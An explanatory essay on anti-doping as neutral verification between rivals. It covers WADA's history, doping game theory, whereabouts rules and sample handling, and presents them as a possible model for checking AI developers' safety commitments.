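# Anti-doping agencies as neutral verifiers, and what their record suggests for checking rival AI developers

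## Why rival athletes needed an outside checker, and how WADA was set up (to 2003)

Anti-doping is the system of rules, tests and penalties that organised sport uses to try to stop athletes from improving their performance with prohibited drugs and methods. Its central body is the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a foundation headquartered in Montreal that the Olympic movement and the world's governments have run jointly since 1999. WADA writes the common rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code, and approves the laboratories that analyse athletes' samples. It collects very few samples itself, leaving that to national agencies and sports federations, and much of its work is checking whether they do it properly.

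Sport is therefore a long-running case of rivals letting a third party check them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) may need something similar if each would keep a costly safety commitment only while it trusts its competitors to keep theirs. How far this analogy holds depends on who tests, pays and judges in sport, and on what happened when a checker turned out to be working for the side it checked.

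### The doping dilemma

Suppose two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Doping costs 10 in damaged health. If only one of them dopes, the doper wins 90% of the time. If both dope, or neither does, each wins half the time. One athlete's expected result, after health costs, is then:

| | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete stays clean | 50 | 10 |
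| Athlete dopes | 80 | 40 |

Doping raises an athlete's payoff from 50 to 80 if the rival is clean, and from 10 to 40 if the rival dopes. The athlete therefore gains 30 by doping, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both dope and end up with 40 each, when they could have had 50 by staying clean. Promising each other to stay clean doesn't help much, since neither can see whether the other keeps the promise.

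Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Haugen (2023), in *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport*, credits the Norwegian philosopher Gunnar Breivik with first recognising it in doping, in 1987. Many later papers start from the formal version in Haugen (2004), *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*. In that model the drug always works, so an athlete who dopes alone takes the whole prize *a*. A doper has a probability *r* of being exposed and losing *c*, and both athletes dope whenever *a* is greater than 2*rc*. That condition is easy to meet at the top of a sport, where a few people earn a great deal and most earn almost nothing.

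Two of Haugen's later observations limit what the model can justify. Hard training has the same structure as doping: it is a burden, it helps against a rival who doesn't do it, and its advantage cancels out when everybody does it. So a federation cannot use the dilemma alone to decide which practices to forbid, and the case against doping needs other grounds, such as health or fairness. Haugen also notes that the condition requires a prize more than twice the cost of competing for it, which is rare in ordinary competitive markets.

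### How much testing would be enough

A tester who catches a doper with probability *p* changes these payoffs. A caught athlete loses any prize and pays a fine worth another 60 (in real sport the penalty is mostly a ban and the income lost during it). Doping against a clean rival then brings 90(1 − *p*) − 10 − 60*p*, or 80 − 150*p*, while staying clean still brings 50, so the two are equal at *p* = 0.20. Doping against a doping rival brings 50(1 − *p*) − 10 − 60*p*, or 40 − 110*p*, while staying clean brings 10, so the two are equal at *p* = 30/110, about 0.27. The second figure ignores what a clean athlete gains when the tester catches the rival.

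Without the fine, a doper risks only the prize, and the same calculation gives 0.33 and 0.60. So the penalty matters a good deal, at least if *p* stays fixed.

When *p* is between 0.20 and 0.27, whether athletes dope depends on what they believe about each other. At *p* = 0.25, doping against a clean rival brings 42.5, less than the 50 from staying clean, so two athletes who trust each other both stay clean. But doping against a doper brings 12.5, more than the 10 from staying clean, so two athletes who distrust each other both dope, under the same tests and the same fine. Eber (2008), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, reached a game of this shape by adding athletes' attachment to fair play to Haugen's model. The game is then a stag hunt, in which staying clean together is better for both but doping is the less risky choice. Eber concludes that athletes need a reliable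 way to coordinate their intentions. A tester whom both sides believe could provide one, so a tester's reputation matters as well as its detection rate.

Weak testing may be worse than none. At *p* = 0.10 both athletes still dope, and each now expects 29 instead of 40 because they face fines on top of the health costs. In 2004 Haugen also warned, based on his own game-theory models, that anti-doping work with little or no effect can leave athletes worse off.

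The 0.27 figure leaves out what an athlete gains when a rival is caught. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) assumes that when the tester disqualifies one athlete, the other wins. Staying clean against a doper is then worth 10 + 90*p*, since the clean athlete gets the prize whenever the tester catches the rival. If both athletes dope, each also gets the prize when the tester catches only the other, so doping is worth 40 − 60*p* − 50*p*². Setting the two equal gives a break-even point of about 0.19, slightly below the figure for a clean rival. This calculation values an inherited win at the full 100, but a medal that arrives years later may be worth much less.

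Berentsen shows that the pure dilemma arises only when competitors are equal, which real athletes are not. When they are unequal, each may dope some of the time, and for some parameter values the favourite is more likely to dope than the underdog, yet less likely to win than if no drug existed. He also finds no equilibrium in which either competitor expects to do better with doping available than without it, which gives athletes themselves a strong reason to want regulation. *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) extends the model to larger fields. If prizes fall by equal steps from first place to last, either everyone dopes or nobody does, as with two athletes. If prizes are concentrated at the top, some may dope while others stay clean, and this can happen under a wider range of conditions as the field grows. The thresholds of 0.20 and 0.27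 therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not targets for a real testing programme.

### Who decides how much to test

The argument so far treats *p* as given. But somebody has to choose *p* and pay for it, and their incentives matter as much as the athletes'.

Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, starts with an enforcer who sincerely wants clean sport but finds testing costly. The harm from undetected doping is *X*, a test costs *C*, the athlete gains *B* from doping, and the penalty is *P*. Athletes would dope if the enforcer never tested, but if it always tested they would stay clean and the tests would be wasted. In the only stable outcome, the athlete stays clean with probability (*X* − *C*)/*X* and the enforcer tests with probability *B*/*P*. With a harm of 100 and a test costing 20, athletes stay clean 80% of the time. Doubling the penalty doesn't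 change that 80%, because the enforcer responds by testing half as often. Kirstein then makes the tests free but fallible, and full deterrence is still impossible, since an enforcer who expects athletes to be clean has no reason to believe a positive result.

This seems to contradict the worked example, where the fine helped. The difference is whether the enforcer can commit in advance to a testing rate. If he can, he deters doping once that rate multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. Kirstein cites Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee, who showed in 1989 that a government may do better by delegating audits to an independent authority, because this commits it to an audit strategy. On this reasoning, an outside checker is valuable because it keeps testing when everyone appears to be clean, instead of cutting back to save money.

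Kirstein's enforcer wants to catch dopers, but Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016), in *Nobody's Innocent*, ask what happens when the tester also sells the event. They add spectators, sponsors and broadcasters who leave after a scandal but cannot tell a clean race from one in which nobody was tested. In their numerical example, if the athlete dopes, the organiser's payoff is 4 from testing, because the scandal drives the audience away, and 5 from not testing. If the athlete is clean, the payoffs are 6 and 7, because testing costs money. So the organiser doesn't test, and the athlete dopes. With the same numbers, the athlete would dope only a quarter of the time if the audience stayed whatever happened. The audience's reaction to scandal makes doping more common because it hurts the organiser who exposes it.

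Buechel and colleagues examine the remedy of letting outsiders see whether serious testing took place, even when the tests found nothing. This makes a doping-free outcome possible but does not guarantee it, because doping also remains an equilibrium. They count WADA and the national anti-doping bodies among the "organizers" because they do not consider these agencies independent of sport. In their model, a new agency with the old incentives would therefore behave like the old organisers.

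### Checking by federations and states

Before 1999, sports bodies largely checked their own competitions. The International Olympic Committee (IOC), which owns the Games, set up a Medical Commission in 1967 that issued its first list of prohibited substances, according to *Performance enhancing hormone doping in sport*, and the international federations policed their own events. From the mid-1970s they tested for anabolic steroids, but mostly at competitions, so an athlete could stop taking them beforehand. Sports bodies also did not always act on a positive result. *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) reports that a 17-year-old East German sprinter tested positive for steroids at the 1975 European junior championships and that the European athletics body did not publish the result.

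By the late 1990s the testing system looked large. Berentsen cites IOC statistics of 24 accredited laboratories and more than 100,000 samples, about 1.6% of them positive. That rate is equally consistent with little doping and with tests that missed most doping.

East Germany is the best-documented case of a state that took over the checking of its own athletes. After the state collapsed, Werner Franke, a cell biologist, and Brigitte Berendonk, a former Olympic discus thrower, recovered classified theses, research reports and secret-police files. They found that on 23 October 1974 a commission of the ruling party's Central Committee approved a plan that made steroids an integral part of training, put the state Sports Medical Service in charge of distributing them, and called for research into avoiding detection abroad. More than 2,000 athletes preparing for international competition received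 drugs each year. *State-sponsored doping in GDR elite sport* estimates that up to 15,000 people were affected in all, most of them minors.

The Central Doping Control Laboratory in Kreischa, near Dresden, was accredited by the IOC and officially existed to detect drugs, but Franke and Berendonk write that it served mainly to keep East German athletes from failing tests elsewhere. After a champion shot-putter tested positive in Helsinki in 1977, the authorities required every athlete to give a urine sample a few days before leaving for any competition with doping controls. Special couriers took the samples to Kreischa. The laboratory sent coded results, first by telephone and then in writing, to Manfred Höppner, deputy director of the Sports Medical Service, and athletes whose samples still showed drugs stayed at home. Officials called this *Ausreisekontrolle* (departure control).

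Accreditation thus correctly certified that the Kreischa laboratory could detect steroids, but nobody outside checked how it used that ability. The state used the same sensitive tests that could catch doped athletes to determine when it could safely send them to compete. An inspector who examined only the laboratory's technical skill would have found nothing wrong. Höppner also sat on international commissions, where he learned in 1981 and 1982 that the IOC meant to introduce a test for testosterone, and he passed the warning back to East Germany. East German doctors had been injecting athletes with testosterone in the last weeks before competitions because no test for it existed. In June 1981 a group of professors met in Leipzig to look for substitutes, and the state pharmaceutical firm went on to develop a nasal spray.

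Some evidence suggests that better checking would have made a difference. The best results in women's throwing events fell sharply after 1989, when some testing outside competition began. The women's Olympic shot-put champion of 1996 would have come only sixth in 1980. Franke and Berendonk attribute the fall to the new tests, but the East German doping programme disappeared at almost the same time, so the tests probably don't explain all of it.

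The Festina affair showed that a commercial sport had noticed little of the doping among its athletes, even though no state was protecting them as one had at Kreischa. On 8 July 1998, days before the start of the Tour de France, French customs officers stopped a car driven by Willy Voet, an assistant with the Festina cycling team. They found a large stock of drugs, including erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that increases endurance by raising the number of red blood cells. The team's director admitted to organised doping, and the race organisers expelled the team. Police then searched other teams' hotels, riders staged protests on the road, and several teams left the race. Fewer than 100 of the 189 starters reached Paris.

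Customs officers and police uncovered the scheme after the sport's own testers had failed to, partly because tests could not yet tell injected EPO from the body's own. The cycling federation could only measure the share of red cells in a rider's blood. As Berentsen explains, it barred riders above 50% from racing for at least fifteen days and presented this as a health measure, apparently to avoid lawsuits. Riders could therefore use EPO without being barred as long as they did not exceed 50%. The police, unlike any federation, could carry out searches and arrests, and they had no commercial interest in the race.

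The IOC's position was awkward too. Shortly before WADA was created, IOC president Juan Antonio Samaranch had suggested that sport should accept doping as long as it was safe. Haugen and colleagues report that his remark drew a fierce reaction from the public and from within sport.

### The settlement of 1999 to 2003

The IOC held a World Conference on Doping in Sport in Lausanne from 2 to 4 February 1999. It was in a weak position because a scandal over bribes in the award of the 2002 Winter Games to Salt Lake City had broken two months earlier. Government ministers arrived unwilling to accept a new agency controlled by the IOC. The closing declaration called for an independent international agency in time for the 2000 Sydney Games, and the IOC promised 25 million dollars to start it. The declaration also set a two-year ban as the standard penalty for a first serious offence, but allowed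 exceptions in special circumstances, which let reluctant federations sign.

WADA was founded on 10 November 1999 as a foundation under Swiss private law. Its first president, the Canadian lawyer Richard Pound, was a senior IOC member, which did little to reassure those who had wanted the agency to be independent of the IOC. The real concession to governments was the Foundation Board, WADA's highest body, where they hold as many seats as the Olympic movement (the IOC, the federations, the national Olympic committees and athletes' representatives). In 2001 the board chose to move the headquarters from Lausanne, the IOC's home city, to Montreal.

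Funding is split the same way. The IOC paid for the first two years, and since 2002 the Olympic movement and governments have each owed half of the regular budget. Governments divide their half by continent: Europe pays 47.5%, the Americas 29%, Asia 20.46%, Oceania 2.54% and Africa 0.5%. The Olympic movement matches government payments dollar for dollar. WADA cannot force a state to pay, and because of the matching rule, it can lose up to twice the amount a government withholds, as the United States later did.

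Equal shares were a compromise between governments, which had run doping programmes, and federations, which had withheld results. Because each can veto the other, neither can easily capture the agency alone. This arrangement gives much less protection where both would prefer not to know, and it leaves WADA answerable to the organisations whose testing it examines.

Before the World Anti-Doping Code, each federation and country had its own list of banned drugs, penalties and procedures, so the same sample could end a career in one sport and bring a warning in another. A second world conference, in Copenhagen in March 2003, adopted the first version of the Code, which took effect on 1 January 2004. The Code makes athletes responsible for any banned substance found in their samples, whether or not they meant to take it, and considers fault only when setting the penalty. Sports bodies accept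 the Code by signing it, and federations that disliked WADA signed mainly because the Olympic Charter makes acceptance a condition of taking part in the Games.

Governments could not sign in the same way, because a state does not normally bind itself to the rules of a Swiss private foundation. In Copenhagen they made a political declaration instead. A binding treaty followed in 2005, when the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and cultural organisation, adopted the International Convention against Doping in Sport. It came into force in 2007, and nearly every country has since joined. The convention commits states to the Code's principles but lets them choose whether to act through legislation, regulation or administrative practice. Some countries now prosecute doping as a crime, while others leave it entirely to sports bodies.

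### Who does what

The Code spreads the work over several kinds of organisation. In its current form, which a revised version will replace on 1 January 2027, the division runs as follows:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the rules | WADA, after consulting sports bodies and governments: the Code, the yearly list of prohibited substances, and the technical standards |
| Testing | National anti-doping agencies in their own countries; international federations for their top athletes; organisers of major events such as the Olympic Games |
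| Analysing samples | Laboratories that WADA has accredited but does not own |
| Judging | A hearing panel first, then on appeal the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in international cases |
| Monitoring the testers | WADA |

The body that orders a test also pays the laboratory, receives the result and decides whether to bring a case. So a national agency controls most of the process, from choosing which athlete to test to accusing one of doping. Many federations now hand these tasks to the International Testing Agency (ITA), a separate non-profit body that began work in 2018, partly to make testing more independent of the people who promote the sport.

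The IOC created CAS in 1984, and a separate council has run it since 1994. Its rulings are final apart from a narrow appeal to Switzerland's federal court. Appeals from athletes below international level usually go to a national tribunal, but WADA can also take those cases to CAS if it thinks the tribunal let an athlete off. This right of appeal is one of the few ways WADA can change the outcome of an individual case.

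WADA mostly supervises other testers. The Code lets it order its own tests only in exceptional circumstances. It audits anti-doping organisations, sends them questionnaires, accredits laboratories, runs a central database where others enter their tests and results, and can seek a finding that an organisation has broken the Code. National agencies and federations pay for the testing, which keeps WADA's costs low and has let a fairly small foundation cover nearly every country and Olympic sport. This arrangement also makes WADA rely largely on records written by others, which Russian officials later exploited.

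## Whereabouts rules and unannounced tests (2004 to the 2027 Code)

### Why tests at competitions are not enough

Athletes could beat the early steroid tests by stopping the drug before a competition. This can still defeat a test on race day, because competition dates are public and part of a drug's benefit outlasts any trace of it. East Germany organised this for its national teams, but a single athlete with some medical advice can do the same.

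In a case decided in 2018, the French government told the European Court of Human Rights that growth hormone and EPO can become undetectable within a few days or even hours. WADA, which intervened in the case, added that some athletes take doses too small for competition tests to find. An athlete with a short warning can also drink a lot of water to dilute their urine, or substitute someone else's. Testers therefore have to arrive during training and without notice, so they must already know where the athlete is.

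WADA's solution is the whereabouts filing, in which athletes state in advance where testers can find them. It has been part of the rules since 2004. According to BusinessMirror's *Euro court says whereabouts system does not violate human rights* (2018), the 2009 revision moved filings online and required athletes to be available for one hour each day. The latest version of the procedure, which WADA approved in December 2025, takes effect with the revised Code on 1 January 2027.

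### How agencies choose whom to test

Under WADA's *International Standard for Testing*, every national agency and federation starts with a risk assessment, which it reviews each year. The assessment covers what the sport demands of the body, which drugs would help, how much money or prestige is at stake, and what investigators already know. A sport doesn't count as low-risk just because few of its athletes have tested positive, since that means little unless the sport was already testing effectively.

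The agency then picks athletes, largely by target testing, which means choosing individuals who show signs of higher risk, such as a sudden improvement, unusual blood values, a coach with a doping history, a contract about to end or a habit of changing address at the last minute. The agency doesn't need the kind of reasonable suspicion that police need for a search. It fills the remaining tests by random selection, usually weighted so that riskier athletes are picked more often. Random tests help deter doping because even an athlete who fits no risk profile might be tested.

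The highest-priority athletes go into the registered testing pool. The agency must plan at least three out-of-competition tests a year for each of them, all including a urine sample. The planned tests may yield fewer samples, because an officer who finds nobody at home can't collect one. In a second tier, called the testing pool, athletes in individual sports file less whereabouts information and the minimum is one planned test a year. Athletes outside both pools must still give a sample whenever a tester with authority asks.

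Agencies don't have to tell athletes or outsiders why they put someone in a testing pool or left them out, though WADA can ask for the criteria and order changes. So athletes in other countries depend on the agency to act in good faith and on WADA to check.

### What athletes file

Athletes in the registered testing pool file every quarter through WADA's central database, called ADAMS. The deadline is the 15th of the month before the quarter starts, so the filing for April to June is due on 15 March. For each day of the quarter it must give:

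- a 60-minute slot between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m., and the place where the athlete will be for the whole of it
- the full address where the athlete will sleep
- the name and address of the main place where the athlete plans to train.

The athlete adds a competition schedule, a photograph and a phone number. Training hours are optional. A road cyclist or sailor with no fixed training ground gives the place where sessions normally start or finish. An entry such as "running in the Black Forest" is too vague and will probably count as a failure.

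Few people know where they will sleep in eleven weeks' time, so athletes file their best guess and correct it as soon as their plans change. New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission tells its athletes to do this always before the day's slot begins, and points them to a phone app. An athlete may leave the filing to a coach or manager but remains responsible for any mistake. (A rough counterpart for an AI developer might be an advance declaration of its computing use.)

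Agencies can also test athletes outside the hour-long slot. The slot mainly fixes one time each day when absence counts against the athlete, and it also makes the rest of the filing more reliable. If testers came only in the slot, an athlete could take a short-lived drug just after it ended and be clean by the next day. WADA therefore requires agencies to attempt at least one test outside the slot, preferably starting at the training location, unless they have intelligence that suggests otherwise.

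### The officer's visit

A doping control officer goes to the filed address unannounced during the slot. If the athlete isn't there, the officer should stay until the hour ends and make reasonable efforts to find them. With five minutes left, the officer should phone as a last resort, unless the agency has said not to. An earlier call would give the athlete more time to tamper with a sample.

If the athlete answers and can come at once, the officer takes the sample and records how long the athlete took to appear. Otherwise the officer reports an unsuccessful attempt, and the athlete is liable for a missed test even if someone finds and tests them later that day. Once an officer has notified an athlete in person, the athlete must stay in view until the sampling is finished, and walking away is a separate and more serious offence than a missed test.

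Athletes who miss a test often blame the officer. Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, an officer's failure to phone the athlete is no defence, but the agency must show that the officer made a reasonable attempt to find them. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS Bulletin* identifies the case of the Bahraini runner Salwa Eid Naser as one that determines what "reasonable" means. Under the 2027 standard, an attempt is reasonable if it would have found an athlete who was at the location given in their filing. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *2027 World Anti Doping Code FAQs* tell track and field athletes that the unit reviews the officer's conduct before it records any missed test.

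### Three failures in twelve months

A filing failure occurs when an athlete files whereabouts information late, leaves something out, gives a wrong address or doesn't keep the information up to date. A missed test occurs when an officer comes during the slot and the athlete is not available at the place they named. Each counts as one whereabouts failure, and any three within 12 months are a violation of the Code, even if every sample the athlete gave in those months was negative.

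Two rules protect athletes who are merely disorganised. An agency must notify the athlete of one failure before it can count another, so unsuccessful visits on two consecutive mornings can't count as two missed tests. After a filing failure, the notice also gives the athlete up to 48 hours to supply the missing information. But once the agency has proved the basic facts, WADA presumes negligence, and the athlete must show that their own carelessness did not contribute to the failure.

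The standard ban is two years, but it can be shorter if the athlete was less at fault. The athlete also loses all individual results from the date of the third failure, unless fairness requires otherwise.

An invented runner who joins the pool in spring 2027 might have this record:

| Date | What happens | Failures that count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | She files for April to June, with a slot at home from 6 to 7 a.m. | 0 |
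| 18 April | She arranges a mountain training camp and updates her slot, hotel and training location the same day | 0 |
| 10 May | Back from the camp, she sleeps at a friend's flat and forgets to update; an officer waits at her home until 7 a.m. | 1 |
| 21 May | She receives notice of the missed test | 1 |
| 15 June | She files on time for July to September | 1 |
| 15 September | She forgets to file for October to December | 2 |
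| 22 September | She receives notice of the filing failure and files the next day | 2 |
| 15 December | She files on time for January to March | 2 |
| 3 March 2028 | She takes an early flight without updating; the officer phones at 6:55 and she answers at the airport | 3 |

The third failure comes within 12 months of the first, so she faces a ban. If the last visit had been on 11 May 2028, the first failure would have expired, leaving her with two failures and a new 12-month period running from 15 September.

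An athlete who misses a test may never have taken a drug. But the officer at her door cannot tell whether she forgot or is evading the test, and if the agency had to prove intent, evasion would nearly always succeed.

### The odds of catching a doper

Suppose an athlete's doping is detectable on 10% of days and a test on such a day catches it 80% of the time. A test on a random day then has an 8% chance of catching it. Three independent tests a year would catch 1 − 0.92³, or 22%, of such dopers, and ten would catch 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Catching 90% would take 28 tests a year.

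In the earlier two-athlete example, the threshold was 20% for athletes who trust each other and about 27% for those who don't. The planned minimum of three random tests, at 22%, falls between the two. All these inputs are invented, but the example shows that a minimum programme could deter athletes who already believe their rivals are clean without deterring anyone else.

The result depends heavily on how often a test falls on a detectable day:

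| Chance that doping is detectable on the day of a test | Caught by 3 tests | Caught by 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 22% | 57% |
| 20% | 41% | 83% |

Targeting can raise that chance without more tests. A tester who knows when athletes in a sport typically dope, for instance during a hard training block two months before a championship, can raise it from the figure in the middle row of the table to the one in the bottom row.

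The tester can also catch more dopers by concentrating tests on the athletes most likely to be doping. Suppose ten athletes in a pool of 100 dope, and the tester has 300 tests. If every athlete gets three, the tester can expect to catch about two dopers. But suppose performance data and tips point to 20 athletes, including eight of the ten dopers. If the tester gives those 20 athletes eleven tests each and the other 80 one each, it can expect to catch about five. If the tips are wrong, this plan does worse than testing everyone equally, and a tester who wants to protect an athlete can leave them out of the targeted group.

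Shorter detection windows, however, make doping harder to catch. An athlete who switches to very small doses might cut the share of days on which the drug is detectable from 10% to 2%, and even ten random tests would then have only a 15% chance of catching them. If a drug clears in twelve hours, an athlete can also take it late in the evening and name a testing slot for the following evening, and tests in that slot will never find it.

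The two unpunished failures may be an even bigger weakness. Suppose the doper doesn't answer the door on any day when doping is detectable. The first two absences bring no ban, so the doper faces a penalty only if at least three visits fall on detectable days within 12 months. With ten random visits a year, and doping detectable on 10% of days, the chance of that is about 7%, compared with 57% for a doper who always opens the door. With three visits a year, it is one in a thousand.

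These figures are the best case for the doper, because they assume the doper avoids the officer every time and never misses a test for an innocent reason. Agencies also treat repeated failures as a reason to target an athlete. If they respond with 20 visits a year, the chance that three fall on days when the drug is detectable rises to about 32%. A third missed test is still a fairly good outcome for a guilty athlete, because the ban is normally two years, compared with the usual four for deliberate steroid use.

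WADA could close this gap by punishing the first or second failure, but it would also punish many more clean athletes who were careless. The limit of three is a compromise between missing dopers and punishing clean athletes. It works tolerably only if agencies visit an athlete more often after the first failure.

### Bans in 2026, and a disputed case

Outsiders mostly hear about athletes who have reached three failures. Agencies report each failure to WADA in confidence and should not reveal that a named athlete has one or two. They may publish totals but don't have to. It is hard to find out how many athletes stop at two failures, though that number would be good evidence of how much evasion the rule permits.

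Bans are not rare, though. In 2026 the Athletics Integrity Unit and the ITA announced whereabouts violations by at least six athletes. Three received the standard two-year ban: the sprinter Fred Kerley (Reuters, *Olympic medallist Kerley handed two-year ban following missed tests*, 2026); the Jamaican long jumper Carey McLeod; and, in November, the muaythai athlete Patrick Lisiecki (International Testing Agency, *The ITA reports that athlete Patrick Lisiecki has been sanctioned*). In September a hearing panel also confirmed three whereabouts failures by the British triathlete Joe Skipper (Mackinnon, *Joe Skipper, Tomás Rodriguez Hernández Receive ADRV Suspensions*, 2026).

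McLeod's record resembles the invented runner's. EssentiallySports' *2X National Champion Voluntary Accepts 2-Year Ban Over Whereabout Failures* (2026) reports that he was absent from his address in June 2025, later listed himself in Arkansas while he was competing in Budapest, and was absent again in May 2026. The Canadian pole vaulter Alysha Newman got a shorter ban of 20 months because the investigators accepted that she had ended her career. According to Associated Press' *Olympic medalist Alysha Newman banned for missed doping controls after ending career* (2026), at her third failure she told the official she had to leave at once to film a television game show.

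The sixth case, that of the Polish cyclist Daria Pikulik, shows how much can depend on dates. By her own account, in Cyclingnews' *Polish rider Daria Pikulik receives backdated suspension for missing three anti-doping tests* (2026), she missed tests in September and October 2023 and a third in September 2024, less than a month before the first would have expired. She keeps the Olympic silver medal she won in August 2024, but she loses every result from December 2024 to June 2026, the period of a backdated 18-month ban that the ITA announced only in October 2026.

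The ITA says Pikulik did not challenge the violation and accepted the proposed penalty. She writes that she spent two years defending her name, and that CAS found her guilty of missing a test in March 2026 but imposed no penalty. Both accounts could be true if CAS ruled only on the missed test and left the ban to the ITA, though neither side says so explicitly. Pikulik blames oversight and a heavy workload for the third failure. Nobody has published evidence that she doped.

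### The privacy objection and FNASS v. France

Some athletes and governing bodies opposed the whereabouts rules, under which an athlete could be banned for sleeping at the wrong address. When the daily one-hour testing slot was introduced in 2009, football's European and world governing bodies rejected individual whereabouts requirements, and 65 Belgian athletes went to court. *The legality of the anti-doping whereabouts rules* records that the Belgian challenge did not overturn the rules. French players' unions and a group of individual athletes brought a similar complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, and the cyclist Jeannie Longo filed a separate application. The Court decided both together on 18 January 2018, as *FNASS and Others v. France*.

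The athletes relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life and the home. They had to report where they slept, even on holiday, and said they could no longer go hiking or camping. Since a stranger might arrive to take urine or blood, the only practical place for the daily hour was often their own home. Two compared their position to that of registered sex offenders or people wearing electronic tags. They proposed milder systems, such as allowing a break after the height of the season or requiring filings only from athletes who had already broken the rules.

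The European Court of Human Rights accepted much of this. It found that the rules reduced athletes' personal autonomy and sometimes made them choose between peace at home and a penalty. Under Article 8, however, a state may interfere with private life if it acts under a clear law, for a legitimate aim, and no more than is necessary in a democratic society. The French rules were public and precise. The Court accepted that they had two legitimate aims: protecting health, including that of young people who copy elite athletes, and protecting the rights of competitors whom dopers would cheat.

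The dispute was therefore mainly about necessity. The judges relied on medical reports about the dangers of doping and on the broad international agreement that unannounced tests are needed, and they gave France wide discretion in how to carry them out. They also counted the safeguards in France's favour. Athletes chose the place and hour, could go to court to challenge their inclusion in the pool, and entered it for only one year at a time, although the agency could renew this. The athletes had not shown that tests confined to training grounds would be enough, given how briefly some drugs are detectable. The Court unanimously found no violation.

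The Court's reasoning was weaker on the evidence that unannounced tests rarely catch anyone. The athletes cited a union study of nine European countries, in which 222 of 13,738 competition tests were positive (1.6%), while 17,166 out-of-competition tests led to only 28 violations (0.16%). They concluded that the tests were ineffective. The Court answered that the low number was due at least in part to deterrence. The figures support neither conclusion. If one athlete in ten doped and was detectable on 2% of days, random tests that detected doping 80% of the time on those days would also have a positive rate of 0.16%.

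The Sports Integrity Initiative (2018) objected that the Court had apparently not considered less intrusive alternatives. This is partly right, because the judges answered the proposal to test only at training grounds but did not discuss requiring athletes to file their whereabouts only after a first violation. That idea would have weakened the system badly, since it would exempt every doper not yet caught. A fixed holiday from the rules would be harder to dismiss for a sport where doping at that time of year brings little benefit, although an athlete could still dope then to build muscle for the next season.

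The judgment also concerned French rules that differed from the 2027 standard. France counted failures over 18 months instead of 12 and required the daily slot to fall between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. The Court held that a state may impose obligations of this kind, but it did not hold that every later version is proportionate. It also warned that the burden could be a concern when an agency keeps the same athlete in the pool for many years.

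## Sealed samples and accredited laboratories (2004 to the 2027 Code)

### Collecting the sample

After an officer finds the athlete, the athlete's urine still has to reach a laboratory unchanged. The procedure must guard against two opposite frauds. An athlete, or an official protecting one, may try to substitute clean urine. An official may also try to add a banned drug to an innocent athlete's sample, and a guilty athlete may later claim that this happened.

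The athlete must stay in view from notification onwards, so WADA limits what they may do before giving the sample. After a race they may attend the medal ceremony, give interviews or sit in an ice bath, but they may not normally shower. The officer must refuse any delay during which nobody could watch the athlete. An unwatched athlete could empty their bladder and refill it with someone else's urine through a catheter, so this step depends entirely on the official paying attention.

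At the control station the athlete chooses a collection vessel and checks that its seal is intact. An official of the same sex then goes with them and must have a clear view of the urine leaving the body, so the athlete has to move any clothing that blocks the view. The rule is humiliating, but dopers have carried clean urine into the room in hidden bags and tubes. The athlete may bring a representative to the session, but the representative may not watch this part. One official's word is therefore often the only evidence of what happened when substitution was easiest. If the athlete is a minor, a second adult watches the official.

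Next the athlete picks a kit containing two bottles, A and B. An official who had contaminated one kit couldn't know which one the athlete would take, though contaminating all of them would still work. The athlete and the officer check that the code numbers in the kit match. The athlete then pours at least 30 millilitres of urine into the B bottle and at least 60 into the A bottle, and closes both with caps that should show damage if anyone forces them open. The athlete keeps hold of the urine until both bottles are closed, so nobody else can add anything to it.

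The B sample stays sealed in a second bottle so that it can settle a later dispute, such as a claim that someone contaminated the A sample after the laboratory opened it. Both sides therefore have to trust the bottle. WADA requires bottles to withstand −80 °C, survive at least three freeze-thaw cycles and work for at least ten years. A testing institute independent of the manufacturer has to confirm this. Russian officials nevertheless found a way to open sealed bottles, and manufacturers later redesigned them.

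The athlete leaves a little urine in the vessel, and the officer measures its specific gravity (its density compared with water), because very dilute urine may contain too little of a drug to detect. If the reading is too low, the athlete has to wait, preferably without drinking, and give another sample. Drinking more while waiting can count as tampering. All the samples go to the laboratory, which analyses both if there are two, and gives priority to the first and the densest of the others if there are more. Keeping the first sample prevents an athlete from gaining by waiting for a drug to clear.

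Finally, the officer completes the doping control form, which records the times, the sample code, any irregularities, the athlete's complaints, and the medicines and supplements the athlete reports taking in the past seven days. Both sign it, and the officer offers the athlete a copy. The signed form makes it hard for either to invent a defect months later. But the signatures are useful only because the officer and the athlete normally have opposite interests. If they are working together, they can sign a false form, and there may be nobody else in the room with a reason to object.

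### Transport and the coded sample

The organisation that collected the sample must keep a chain of custody, a record of where the bottles are, who holds them and who has access to them. Urine must be sent to the laboratory as soon as possible, and within seven days unless the delay is outside the agency's control. Blood spoils faster and should normally arrive within two to four days, depending on the test. If bottles or paperwork go missing, the collectors check the record, and the agency that ordered the test considers whether to void the sample.

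An investigator can use the chain of custody to see who had the opportunity to swap a bottle, provided that the people making the entries were honest, but it doesn't physically prevent a swap. The seals and the record support each other, since anyone swapping a bottle has to open the cap undetected and also explain the gap in the record.

The laboratory receives the sample's code but no document with the athlete's name on it. It is also told the athlete's sex and sport, the medicines they reported, whether the test took place at a competition, and which agency ordered it. Withholding the name should stop laboratory staff from favouring a compatriot or targeting a rival, and WADA also forbids them to try to identify athletes.

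The anonymity is fairly weak, though. A small country may have only one world-class woman in a given event, so a laboratory that knows when her agency tests her may be able to identify her sample. The agency also holds the form that links each code to a name, and one employee could tell the laboratory which code to protect. Coding samples therefore works against a biased analyst acting alone, but not against an agency and a laboratory that cooperate.

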